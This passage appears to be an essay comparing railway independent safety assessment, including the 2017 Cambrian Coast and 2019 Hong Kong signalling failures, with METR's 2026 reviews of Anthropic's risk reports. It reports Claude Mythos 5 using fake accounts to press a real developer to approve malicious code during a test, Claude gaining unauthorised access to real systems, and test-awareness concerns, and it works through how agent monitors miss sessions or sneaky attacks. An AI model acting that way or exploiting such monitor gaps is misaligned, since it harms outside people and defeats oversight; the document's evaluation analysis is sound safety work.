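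This is the better option, as long as nobody calls the grades SILs or attaches failure rates to them. The difficult cases will be models near a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its research thresholds, but conceded that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. A graded scheme should make this compulsory by requiring a developer that cannot confidently rule out the higher grade to meet that grade's requirements.

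## Carrying out the assessment and writing the report

An assessor with a clear target still has to decide what to examine, because a large signalling project produces more documents than anyone could check in detail. Regulation 402/2013 lists an assessment body's main tasks but does not prescribe a working method. Jovicic sets out a method with four steps, in which the body gets to know the change and the organisation behind it, plans its own work, compares the proposer's plans with what people did, and writes a report.

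### Deciding where to look

The assessment body begins with the proposer's documents. It needs a complete definition of the new system, including its connections to other equipment and companies. It also needs the proposer's safety and quality procedures, its plan for managing risk, and a description of who does what, including subcontractors. For a new interlocking, these documents should show whether the supplier or the railway is responsible for the machines that move the points. If neither is responsible, the assessor can identify the problem before examining any software.

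The assessment body's plan has to cover every step of the proposer's risk management, but the body can examine some parts more closely than others. Jovicic wants it to examine thoroughly the proposer's organisation, how the proposer applied the risk method, and any hazard that could lead to a collision, a derailment or another well-known kind of railway accident. The body also looks at some medium and low risks in less detail, to check whether the proposer rated them correctly.

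The body may keep the details of this strategy to itself. If a supplier knew that it would trace three particular hazards out of 200, good work on those three would reveal little about the other 197. The final report must later summarise the plan and describe what the body assessed. Other authorities can see the full plan if the proposer agrees.

The assessment body follows the project from its early stages to the end, because a mistake in a specification is easier to correct before anyone has written code from it. A body that joins late should first identify the outstanding problems and tell the proposer about them.

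### Vertical slices and samples

The assessment body spends most of the assessment comparing plans with practice. It checks whether the written procedures are adequate, unless another authority has already certified them, and then checks whether people follow them. Subcontractors count as part of the proposer's organisation, so the body has to check their work too.

The main technique is the vertical slice, which checks one high-risk item through every step of the safety process. For the hazard that points move under a train, the assessor would first ask how the team found it and whether the same method would have found similar hazards, because a proposer can control only the hazards it has identified. The assessor would then trace the hazard to its integrity level, to the requirement that the points stay locked, to the code that locks them, to the test of whether they could be moved with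 a train present, and to the program installed at the station.

Faults often lie between these steps. For example, the test report may record a pass for version 3.1 of the program while the station runs version 3.2. Someone who read all the project's test reports together would find them in order and could easily miss the mismatch.

A slice takes a lot of work, so the assessor cannot do one for every hazard. Neither the regulation nor ISO/IEC 17020 requires a complete check. Jovicic accepts an inspection rate below 100% as long as the samples and slices give the assessor confidence in the system. There is no minimum amount of checking. The right amount depends on how complex and new the technology is, how much risk it creates and how good the proposer's safety culture is.

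One lighter check covers every entry in the hazard log. Each hazard must have someone in charge of it, and the proposer may pass a hazard to another company only if that company has some control over it and agrees in writing.

If the log has 200 entries and the proposer has handled ten of them badly, an assessor who examines 20 entries at random has a 66% chance of picking at least one of the ten. If only one entry is bad, the chance is 10%. Random sampling is therefore a fair test of whether a team is generally careless, but it will probably miss a single serious mistake. To find that mistake, the assessor has to choose the most dangerous items deliberately, and an assessor who misjudges which items are dangerous will examine the wrong ones.

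### Access and the log of findings

The assessment would not work if the supplier chose what the assessor could see. Section 6.4 of CENELEC's EN 50716 prevents this by giving the assessor the right to see documents, witness tests and ask for more verification.

Access during development is more useful to an assessor than a complete set of documents at the end. An assessor who reads early drafts can find a requirement that somebody later deleted, and one who witnesses a test can see whether it passed only on the third attempt. An assessor with the right to ask for more verification does not have to reach a verdict using only the evidence the supplier has produced.

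Jovicic expects the assessment body to report problems promptly, by telephone or email if necessary, and to confirm them in writing afterwards. Each problem goes into a history log with a priority and stays open until the proposer resolves it or the body records it as an open issue in the final report. An assessor who quietly dropped a finding would therefore leave a trace in the log. As with the plan, other authorities can see the log if the proposer agrees.

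### What the report must contain

Annex III of the regulation sets the minimum contents of a safety assessment report:

- the name of the assessment body
- the assessment plan, usually as a summary with a reference to the full version
- the scope of the assessment and its limitations
- what the body did to check compliance with the regulation
- each departure from the regulation, with the body's recommendations
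- each finding that the proposer still disputes
- a clear judgement on whether the proposer applied the risk method correctly and whether the results are suitable for the change to meet its safety requirements
- any application conditions that safe use depends on

A reader can see from the limitations how far to trust the judgement. If the body did not examine the station's power supply, for instance, its favourable conclusion does not cover a power failure. The rule on disputed findings prevents a proposer from removing a finding by refusing to accept it. The body delivers the report to the proposer, and the regulation's list does not include publication.

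### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The closest AI equivalent is METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of the February report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about its staff's use of the model. METR criticised the survey's size, framing and answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

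METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including results from its own tests. METR published both its original review and an updated version reflecting Anthropic's planned corrections, and advised readers to use the original. Publishing both lets readers see what the reviewer found before the client responded, as a railway history log does.

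Anthropic's next risk report, published in August, has 186 pages and covers February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic breaks its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, some with several parts, which gives a reviewer specific statements to check.

In October, METR published its view of that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".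 Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

A railway assessor would treat such a result as a serious finding, because the system may be safe but the safety case does not show why. If the risk is low because the models cannot do much damage, the argument also becomes weaker with each more capable model.

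### The November assessment

METR had much better access for its next review. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with its researchers. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews.

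The main question was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of progress as an early warning. It wrote in its public report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", so readers could not tell how close its estimate was to the threshold. Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

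In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

METR also estimated the pace of improvement as of October. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. A benchmark index gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but this interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it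 was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, but called this guess substantially uncertain. Its interviews and data helped it discount weaker evidence, such as informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight because a researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run.

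Much of the reasoning behind these estimates is missing from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which serves the same purpose as the limitations section of a railway report.

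### Terms that change with each review

METR had also made a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research before the model was released. METR (2026) reported in September that it had relied mainly on information from Anthropic and had run a few tests of its own. The table compares these three engagements with a railway assessment.

| | Railway assessor | METR on Mythos 5.1, September | Jurkovic and colleagues, October | METR on automated research, November |
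|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | All project documents, and the right to witness tests | The model with visible reasoning, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and one interview | Anthropic's internal risk report | The private risk report, internal data and about fifteen interviews |
| Time | From an early stage to the end of the project | Ten business days with the model | A lightweight review, published two months after the risk report | Eleven weeks |
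| Scope | The whole change, in most depth where the assessor sees most risk | One model's ability to do AI research | One section of the risk report | Another section, and the pace of Anthropic's research |
| Right to publish | Report goes to the proposer | Anthropic could edit the summary | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and did so heavily |
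| Disagreement | Report lists every finding still in dispute | METR had to approve the final text | METR kept its conclusions and published its criticisms | METR controlled its conclusions and published where it differed |

The same evaluator and developer worked under three sets of terms in just over two months, and Jurkovic and colleagues expect the terms to change again in future work. A railway assessor can compare projects because the assessor's rights stay the same, but a reader of METR's reviews has to check the terms of each one before deciding how much to trust a favourable verdict.

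The terms improved in one respect, since a right to redact is better than a right to veto. But the review with the most access also had the most evidence removed. In May, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could still state that the participating companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond the exceptions noted in the text. Evaluators who see more confidential information have more to leave out, so better access does not automatically give the public better evidence.

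Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because details of how a company speeds up its research could help competitors do the same. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The problem is that Anthropic alone decided what to remove. Railways also keep project details confidential, but a public authority can ask for the assessor's plan and log. A government institute that had the unredacted METR assessment could similarly check it without publishing it.

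METR also went beyond a railway assessor's remit. The proposer decides whether a railway change is significant, and Jovicic excludes that decision from the assessment. METR's most important finding in November was about a similar decision, whether Anthropic's models had reached the point that calls for more caution. Assessing that decision makes sense for AI, because a developer that wrongly decides its models are below the threshold may never start the stricter process that an outsider could check.

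### Publishing evidence as well as verdicts

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that much of the talk about "verifying" AI companies' safety claims is premature. The companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise to confirm or refute cleanly, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, wants outsiders to act more like scientists by forming their own hypotheses about risk and looking for evidence in many ways.

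This differs from rail, where an assessor can start from a written requirement. Reviews of company reports are still useful despite Cotra's argument. METR found the miscounted survey answer by reviewing one, and someone found the gap between the public and private estimates only by comparing the two versions. The October review shows the limits of the method more clearly, because the reviewers had only the report to work from and could not independently confirm that the monitoring worked as described.

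Cotra also wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other companies could copy safety methods that work, outside scientists could contribute, and readers could tell good evaluators from lenient ones. Railways rely on accreditors to judge their assessors. AI evaluators have no accreditor, so readers have to rely more on the published evidence. Cotra accepts that evaluators cannot publish everything. METR described the methods it used to investigate a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, but did not include its prompts or code.

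A compliance review, in which an outsider checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, can deal with questions that have clear answers. If the framework requires tests before each release, the reviewer can compare the dates of the tests and the release, read the results that managers saw, and ask the testers whether anyone overruled them. Like a railway assessor, the reviewer is comparing plans with practice, and needs records and interviews more than access to the model.

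A company can also pass a compliance review by following a poor framework perfectly, so reviewers should report separately on whether the company kept its commitments and whether those commitments were enough. Vague commitments make compliance harder to check. A reviewer can establish whether a company ran a test within six months, but judging whether it made a "strong argument" for safety, as Anthropic's policy now recommends, requires expertise.

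### Secure access

Evaluators who hold a developer's secrets become targets. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents in a security update. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and used a large amount of credits. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

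As a precaution, the developer can keep the most sensitive data on its own computers and let the evaluators work there. This protects the data but reveals the assessment strategy, because the developer can see which files the evaluators open. In the November assessment, each request also showed Anthropic what METR was interested in, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. Evaluators could hide their priorities by asking for whole categories of records and choosing their samples privately. An agreement could also require the developer to explain each refusal, and the evaluator would list the refusals and explanations in its report.

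Evaluators who run tests must also protect outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was then its standard practice, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

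The institute and Anthropic each published an analysis in October. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved or because the models were more aware that they were in a test. Readers can see the dispute because both sides published, but they have to piece it together from two documents, whereas a railway report would list it in one place.

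### A vertical slice through one claim

The same technique can test a developer's claim. Suppose a developer states that if one of its AI agents attacks an outside computer, staff will find out and stop the agent within a day. An automated monitor reads each agent's session transcript and alerts staff to anything suspicious. In tests, the monitor caught 95% of attacks. The figures are invented, but several of the problems in this example are real.

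**Threat.** The assessor first asks how an agent could reach an outside computer. The developer's list of threats would be incomplete if it included only agents that have permission to use the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the real internet. A railway assessor would treat the outside partner that built all four tests as part of the developer's organisation, and would check who was responsible for keeping the tests offline.

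**Safeguard.** Next, the assessor checks whether the monitor suits the threat. A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards can stop a week-long attack, but it cannot undo a five-minute data theft. To prevent the theft, the developer needs a control that blocks the action. Anthropic makes separate claims about reversible and irreversible harm, and the assessor should require the same distinction here. The claim about stopping an agent within a day can then cover only attacks that are slow or whose effects staff can reverse.

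**Test result.** The developer planted 200 transcripts of attacks among ordinary ones, and the monitor caught 190. With a sample of this size, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 9%. The assessor would then read some of the planted transcripts to check whether the attacks are obvious. If they are, the monitor will do worse against an agent that hides what it is doing. OpenAI advises treating a model's score as a lower bound, but a monitor's score has to be treated as an upper bound, because a more determined attacker would lower it.

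**Deployed setting.** The last check is whether the tested monitor reads every session in practice. The assessor should start from an independent record, such as the logs of the computers that run the agents, because the monitor's own records leave out any session it never received. The assessor could draw 300 sessions at random from those logs and look for each one in the monitor's records. If all 300 were there, the assessor could be 95% confident that the monitor missed fewer than about 1% of sessions.

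Suppose instead that 60 are missing, because one team runs its agents on a system that nobody connected to the monitor. Suppose also that staff act on only nine alerts in ten within a day. If attacks are as likely on one system as on another, the chance that staff stop one in time is

0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.68.

The developer's figure of 95% was correct for the monitor, but the company as a whole would fail to stop almost one attack in three.

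Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for unauthorised access and found three incidents. Staff noticed only in August, while assembling material for METR, that the search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. Collecting records for an outside review can therefore expose a problem before the reviewers have read anything.

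Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is far more than a railway assessor could sample, but an assessor would still want people to read some of the transcripts rejected at each stage, because the first scan could miss an unusual kind of connection and Claude might fail to recognise misconduct by another Claude model.

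ai.rud.is describes a similar gap in a safeguard for released models. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers, the programs that filter dangerous requests and answers, for eleven months. It then revised an earlier judgement about the risk from chemical and biological weapons. A test of how well a filter recognises dangerous requests would not reveal such a gap unless someone also checked where the filter was running.

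In the invented example, the assessor's report would confirm the 95% result for the planted attacks, but only for sessions that the monitor reads. It would record the unconnected system and the slow responses as separate findings, each with a priority. Under the railway rules, the assessor could not tell the developer how to connect the missing system. If the developer argued that this team's agents were harmless and left them unmonitored, the report would list the disagreement, and its application conditions would exclude those agents from the claim.

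## Two signalling failures and what the assessors had done

An assessor can follow a sound procedure and still not stop a dangerous fault from reaching the railway. In Wales in 2017 and Hong Kong in 2019, computer signalling failed even though an independent safety assessor had earlier raised a serious concern about it. The official investigations are detailed enough to separate four kinds of failure:

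- **Scope.** Nobody asked the assessor to examine the part that failed.
- **Evidence.** The documents and tests on hand did not address the danger.
- **Judgement.** Someone knew enough to see the problem, or at least to keep asking, and decided wrongly.
- **Authority.** The assessor raised a real problem but could not stop the work.

### A restart on the Cambrian Coast line

Trains on the Cambrian lines in Wales have run without lineside signals since 2011, as a British pilot of the European Train Control System. A computer called the radio block centre, at the Machynlleth control centre, sends each train its permission to move and its maximum speed. The driver sees the speed on a screen, and equipment on the train enforces it.

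In October 2017, seven temporary speed restrictions applied on the coast line, all to protect level crossings where people needed more time to see a train coming. Signallers entered the restrictions in a separate system called GEST, which passed them to the radio block centre.

*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, reconstructs the events. Just after 23:00 on 19 October, the radio block centre restarted itself, as it was programmed to do when it received a conflicting request from a train. This happened 10 to 12 times a year. Each restart wiped the temporary restrictions from the radio block centre's memory. GEST was supposed to reload them automatically, but this time it did not.

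The signallers' screen nevertheless showed all the restrictions as loaded. Their procedure was to compare the screen with a printed list and, if the two matched, release the system for service. Trains were moving again by about 23:19.

The next morning, three trains passed over the line and their drivers reported nothing wrong. At about 10:02, a fourth train ran at about 80 km/h through a 30 km/h restriction between Barmouth and Llanaber. At that speed, someone at a crossing has 4.5 seconds' warning instead of the normal 12. Nobody was hurt, and the driver reported the fault.

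Staff restored normal service at 15:50, after deleting GEST's database and re-entering the restrictions by hand. In doing so, they lost data that would have helped the investigators.

### Why the screen was wrong

One part of the GEST server's program exchanged messages with the radio block centre, and another exchanged messages with the signallers' terminal. A third part, the "Operation thread", carried data between these two, and it had stopped working.

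The two outer parts kept running. Each checked its own connection every half second. Both connections were intact, so neither part raised an alarm. Nothing supervised the Operation thread. The terminal received new data only when something changed, so it still showed the restrictions as they were before the restart, marked with green flags. The button for releasing the system also became active, although GEST should have blocked it.

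The probable cause was a corrupted database. GEST stored each restriction in two forms, one giving its position in kilometres and the other its distance from a beacon on the track, and matched them by an identity code. In laboratory tests, the Operation thread stopped when it could not find a matching pair. Because the data had been deleted, RAIB could not confirm that this had happened in Wales, but extensive testing produced no other explanation.

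There were two signs of trouble, both easy to miss. An "unknown exception" message would have appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally worked. On the signallers' screen, the green flags would have come back all at once instead of one by one, but nobody had asked signallers to watch for that.

### The requirement nobody wrote down

The specification for the train control system required speed information to meet SIL 4. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, had designed GEST only to SIL 2 and relied on the signallers' check to make up the difference.

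That check could work only if the screen got its information by a different path from the one that loaded the restrictions. Suppose, with invented figures, that loading fails once in 1,000 restarts and that signallers overlook one failure in 100 when the screen is accurate. Then one restart in 100,000 is dangerous. If the loading fault also freezes the screen, the signallers can't see the failure, and one restart in 1,000 is dangerous.

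Neither the system requirements nor the software requirements called for separate paths. Ansaldo STS engineers in France wrote the software requirements. Their colleagues in Spain wrote the program, probably without knowing that the paths had to be separate. Both functions ended up depending on the Operation thread.

The project's hazard log contained a relevant safety requirement, that the data on the screen must always match the data in the radio block centre. Engineers had traced this requirement to validation test 27, but the test did not cover a software failure of this kind, and Ansaldo STS could not produce a written analysis of one. To find this gap, an assessor had to read the test and ask whether it could fail, because checking only that each requirement led to a test would have shown nothing missing.

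### What each reviewer examined

Several organisations reviewed some part of the system.

| Reviewer | What it examined | Why the fault got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's Register Rail, the independent safety assessor | The project's safety case documents | It accepted a French review in place of a full assessment of GEST |
| Network Rail, as the customer | The requirements and safety documents | It had little experience of this technology and did not notice the missing requirement |
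| Network Rail's System Review Panel | The safety case and the issues the assessor had identified | The assessor had closed the issue about GEST |
| SNCF, the French state railway | A safety analysis of a French high-speed line's whole control system | It was reviewing a different project, at an earlier stage |
| Notified body | Compliance with the EU's interoperability specification | GEST lay outside that specification |

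The French review mattered because Ansaldo STS had based its safety argument for GEST in Wales on a version it was developing for the LGV Est high-speed line. GEST had no generic product safety case. Hitachi, which later took over Ansaldo STS, told RAIB that producing one would have been impossible because GEST ran on commercially available hardware and software.

Lloyd's Register Rail raised a category 1 observation, its most serious grade, because it had seen no full independent assessment of the correct French version. Ansaldo STS replied that SNCF had not required a product safety case, and sent SNCF's review instead. The review listed five issues relevant to GEST, all closed. Lloyd's Register Rail took this as proof of an independent assessment and closed its observation.

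SNCF had carried out its review before the control system entered service on the French line, and the design then changed. The track maintenance staff who entered the restrictions there worked at a different site from the signallers, so checking the screen after every restart would have been awkward. The engineers therefore made the French radio block centre keep its restrictions through a restart. They did this for convenience, but it also removed the danger. Ansaldo STS could have made the same change in Wales, but considered it unnecessary because the signallers there checked the screen.

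### Four kinds of failure in Wales

RAIB does not assign blame or use these four categories, but its findings fit them fairly well.

The failure of **scope** was that nobody outside Ansaldo STS had clear instructions to examine GEST's requirements critically. RAIB states in its summary that Network Rail and the assessor had to review the design documentation. But it reports in its detailed analysis that the surviving instructions did not tell the assessor or Network Rail's review groups to assess the GEST specifications critically. The assessor could have read the documents without thinking its job included looking for missing requirements.

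SNCF's review was weak evidence because it covered another railway and an unfinished design. It could show that someone independent had looked at the French system, but not that GEST was safe in Wales, where a restart erased the restrictions and signallers had to check them.

The assessor showed poor judgement in closing the category 1 observation. It had asked the right question but accepted an answer that did not address it. It could have asked Ansaldo STS for more justification or reported the matter to the review panel. RAIB thinks it "possible" that the panel would then have demanded more assurance about the design. RAIB is more confident about a rigorous product safety case, which it says would "probably" have exposed the problem.

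There was no obvious failure of authority. An open category 1 observation would have gone to a panel with the power to refuse the safety case, but the assessor did not use this route to escalate the problem.

### Recommendations and repairs

RAIB made five recommendations in December 2019:

1. Network Rail should set out what a customer must do when it buys safety-critical software.
2. Hitachi should review how it develops such software and demonstrates its safety.
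3. The industry should collect and share lessons from software failures.
4. Network Rail should preserve the data that investigators need after a failure on the Cambrian lines.
5. Hitachi should provide a technical solution that meets SIL 4.

RAIB also reminded assessors to be especially careful when a safety argument relies on earlier use by a project that did not follow the standards. Before accepting another reviewer's conclusions, they should find out what that reviewer examined and how thoroughly.

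RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status* (2023) lists the first, second and fourth recommendations as closed by June 2023. "Closed" means the rail regulator has seen evidence of action, or a justification for taking none. It does not mean the action has proved effective. The regulator closed the other two in March 2024, as Stewart told the investigators in *RAIB Report* (2024).

Since May 2022, more than four and a half years after the incident, the Cambrian radio block centre has kept its restrictions when it restarts. Network Rail tested the change, but Stewart explains that testing was not a significant part of the case for the software's integrity, because testing cannot guarantee how software will behave. The case rests mainly on compliance with the CENELEC standards. Compliance was also supposed to protect the original system, but the new design is easier to defend because it no longer needs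 the reload that failed.

In the meantime, staff had to check the restrictions after every restart. At first they re-entered the restrictions by hand and sent out a test train. Later they used a separate data logger to confirm what the system had loaded, which gave them the independent check that the original design lacked.

### A night drill in Hong Kong

The second failure happened before the new signalling had carried any passengers. MTR Corporation, which runs Hong Kong's metro, had contracted a joint venture of Alstom and Thales to replace the signalling on its Tsuen Wan Line. The city's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD), which regulates railway safety, investigated the accident with the help of three outside experts and published its *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019).

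On 18 March 2019, MTR ran a drill with 34 trains to practise for a rush-hour breakdown of the computers that control them. At 02:44, a train entering Central station at 19 km/h and another leaving at 31 km/h collided on the crossover, the track that lets trains move from one line to the other. The driver of the arriving train had pressed the emergency stop button, but too late. The collision damaged three cars of the departing train and derailed two sets of wheels on the arriving one. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day.

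Each section of the line had three computers, called zone controllers. The first ran the trains, and the second kept an identical, constantly updated copy of its data. The third was a "warm standby" that received only some of the data, so that bad data in the first two would not disable it too. The contractor's standard product did not include a third controller, but MTR had asked for one in order to meet its reliability targets.

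The data that the third controller did not receive included the "conflict zones", places such as crossovers that only one train may enter at a time. When it took over, it had to rebuild this information by combining its stored description of the line with live data from the track. Because of a programming error made in July 2017, it never ran the routine that did this. Its data therefore contained no conflict zone at Central, and the automatic protection let both trains onto the crossover.

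In Wales, two functions that should have been independent shared a piece of software. In Hong Kong, the engineers had deliberately kept the third controller separate, and the error was in the extra step that this separation required.

### Why tests had missed the error

The contractor's design documents listed some of the data that the third controller would not copy but did not mention the conflict zones. The people who checked and tested the software therefore had no written requirement to test against. The contractor's risk assessment did not fully cover the third controller either.

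After the accident, investigators ran the same software in simulators with the trains in the same positions, and the simulated trains also entered the crossover together. The contractor could have found the error without moving a real train if it had simulated this case. EMSD found that the contractor had never fully tested conflicting routes with the third controller in charge, either before delivery or on the line.

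The government had given legislators a more reassuring account in a paper for a Legislative Council (2019) meeting eleven days after the collision. It reported that the contractor had simulated a switch to the backup computer and then run tests with several trains. This does not necessarily contradict EMSD's finding, because a test can show that the backup takes over without showing that it keeps two trains off the same crossover.

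### What the assessor had warned

MTR's independent safety assessor was the consultancy Arthur D. Little. On 19 October 2018, it told MTR that weaknesses in the safety assurance for the new signalling could lead to unsafe incidents and needed correction. It gave MTR a more detailed opinion on 6 February 2019 and repeated its concerns on 5 March, thirteen days before the collision:

- It did not believe that the system fully complied with recognised international standards.
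- It was very concerned about whether the contractor had followed its own software development process.
- It did not believe that this process suited such a complex system. Many potential safety problems had come to light in the core software after its safety certification, and the assessor considered the likelihood of an unsafe incident unacceptably high.

*MTR Corp blames Thales for crash*, a newspaper article by Tsang, mentions two warnings, about international standards and the development process. EMSD's report confirms both, dates them to February and March, and records the October warning as a third. The official account is more serious than the two warnings in the article suggest, because the assessor had also described the risk of an unsafe incident as unacceptable.

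The assessor had correctly inferred from the way the contractor worked that the software probably contained dangerous mistakes, but none of the warnings identified the programming error.

### Why the drills went on

In response, the contractor carried out extra software checks between October and February, but they did not find the error. MTR, the contractor and the assessor met several times in late February, and MTR then postponed the opening by six months. The contractor promised new software for 24 May.

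But MTR continued the drills with the existing software. They had begun on 16 February, ten days after the assessor's detailed opinion, and five of the nine took place after the assessor's last warning. Roderick Smith, a railway safety expert at Imperial College who advised EMSD, noted that the first eight caused no trouble. However, EMSD's list describes only the ninth as a drill for zone controller failure, so the earlier drills were little evidence that the third controller worked.

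Communication was also poor. The contractor had issued a safety case and a safety certificate, both with restrictions. TPD System Asia, a consultancy that advised EMSD, found them unclear and concluded that people had mistaken a PowerPoint presentation for permission to hold the drills. It also blamed schedule and commercial pressure.

EMSD's advisers put different weight on the assessor's warnings. TPD System Asia listed MTR's failure to fully resolve them before the accident as a contributing factor. Smith stressed that nobody had clearly said that further testing would be an unacceptable risk, or told MTR to stop until the new software was ready. Both points are fair. The assessor was advising on a system due to open to passengers, so MTR could read its warnings as reasons to delay the opening. But each train in a drill has a driver, so MTR should have asked whether the drills were safe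 too when it was warned of an "unacceptably high" likelihood of an unsafe incident.

Waiting for the May software would have prevented the collision that night, but the error might have remained in the new version. Nobody knew about it, so it was not on the list of planned corrections, and EMSD thought there was little chance that the contractor would have found it while preparing that version. A separate team at the supplier had not finished an audit planned for February. EMSD thought this audit might have caught the error, but its consultants thought it might still have missed it.

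### What EMSD said about MTR

According to Tsang, MTR blamed Thales, saying it had made three errors in a 2017 software change. EMSD agreed that the contractor's programming error had caused the collision. But in announcing its findings, EMSD also said that MTR should "avoid over-reliance on the contractor" and be "extra-vigilant at all times", because the project was important and had a non-standard design. It noted that MTR's own investigation had focused on the supplier and left out the role of MTR's project team.

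MTR's position did not change much afterwards. The Legislative Council's *Updated background brief on upgrading signalling system for railway lines* (2021) records that MTR emphasised the contractor's responsibility for providing a safe system, including for tests. MTR also acknowledged that its contract had specified the third controller. The contractor was responsible for the programming, but MTR had asked for an unusual design, and an assessor had been telling MTR that the contractor's methods were inadequate.

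### Four kinds of failure in Hong Kong

The scope of the assessment was a clear failure here. The assessor had to establish that the system was safe before it carried passengers, but did not have to decide whether the software was ready for tests with trains. The government had nevertheless told legislators in a 2019 paper that the assessor was continuously monitoring the whole construction and testing process, which suggested more protection than the assessor's instructions provided.

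The evidence about the third controller was poor because the design documents omitted the conflict zones and nobody tested the dangerous case. The assessor had better evidence about the development process and drew the right general conclusion from it in its warnings.

The main failure of judgement was MTR's. It treated the warnings as important enough to delay the opening but not to stop the drills. The assessor could have made this decision harder to justify by stating what its concerns meant for tests, though its instructions did not require that.

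The assessor could advise MTR, but nothing in EMSD's account suggests that it had the authority to stop the drills. The regulator might have intervened, but MTR had not shared the assessor's latest findings with it, even though MTR and the regulator met regularly.

MTR later agreed to extend the assessor's work to cover the safety of tests with trains, and to set up with the contractor a joint safety committee that would take account of the assessor's views. The government decided that the line would open with only the first two controllers.

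The corrections took years. By late 2022, the contractor's software changes had taken longer and been more complex than planned, and RTHK's *New Tsuen Wan Line signalling system may come in 2025* (2022) reported a further delay. Before the opening, every train completed at least 200 kilometres of test runs over 18 months, according to RTHK's *New Tsuen Wan Line signalling system to go live Mar 15* (2026). The system entered service on 15 March 2026, almost eight years after the original target date. RTHK's *Minor issues, but new signalling system runs well* (2026) reported only small problems on the first day, such as trains stopping slightly out of position.

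### What an AI evaluator could ask for

Two failures are too few to show how often assessors miss faults, and better questions might not have prevented either one. But the failures suggest what an evaluator could ask for to spot similar gaps before a failure.

A developer might argue that a new model is safe partly because outsiders tested the previous one, and partly because a monitor watches its AI agents. The evaluator should ask which version the outsiders tested, what they had agreed to examine and what has changed since. It should also ask who has reviewed each part of the safety argument, and whether those reviewers were told to assess it critically. In Wales, Network Rail had reviewed GEST's requirements, but the surviving instructions did not require Network Rail's review groups or the assessor to assess them critically.

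The evaluator should find out whether the screen that reports the monitor's status depends on the same software as the monitor. The simplest check is to have the developer switch the monitor off without telling the staff who watch the screen. If the screen still shows everything as normal, the developer has the same problem as the signallers at Machynlleth.

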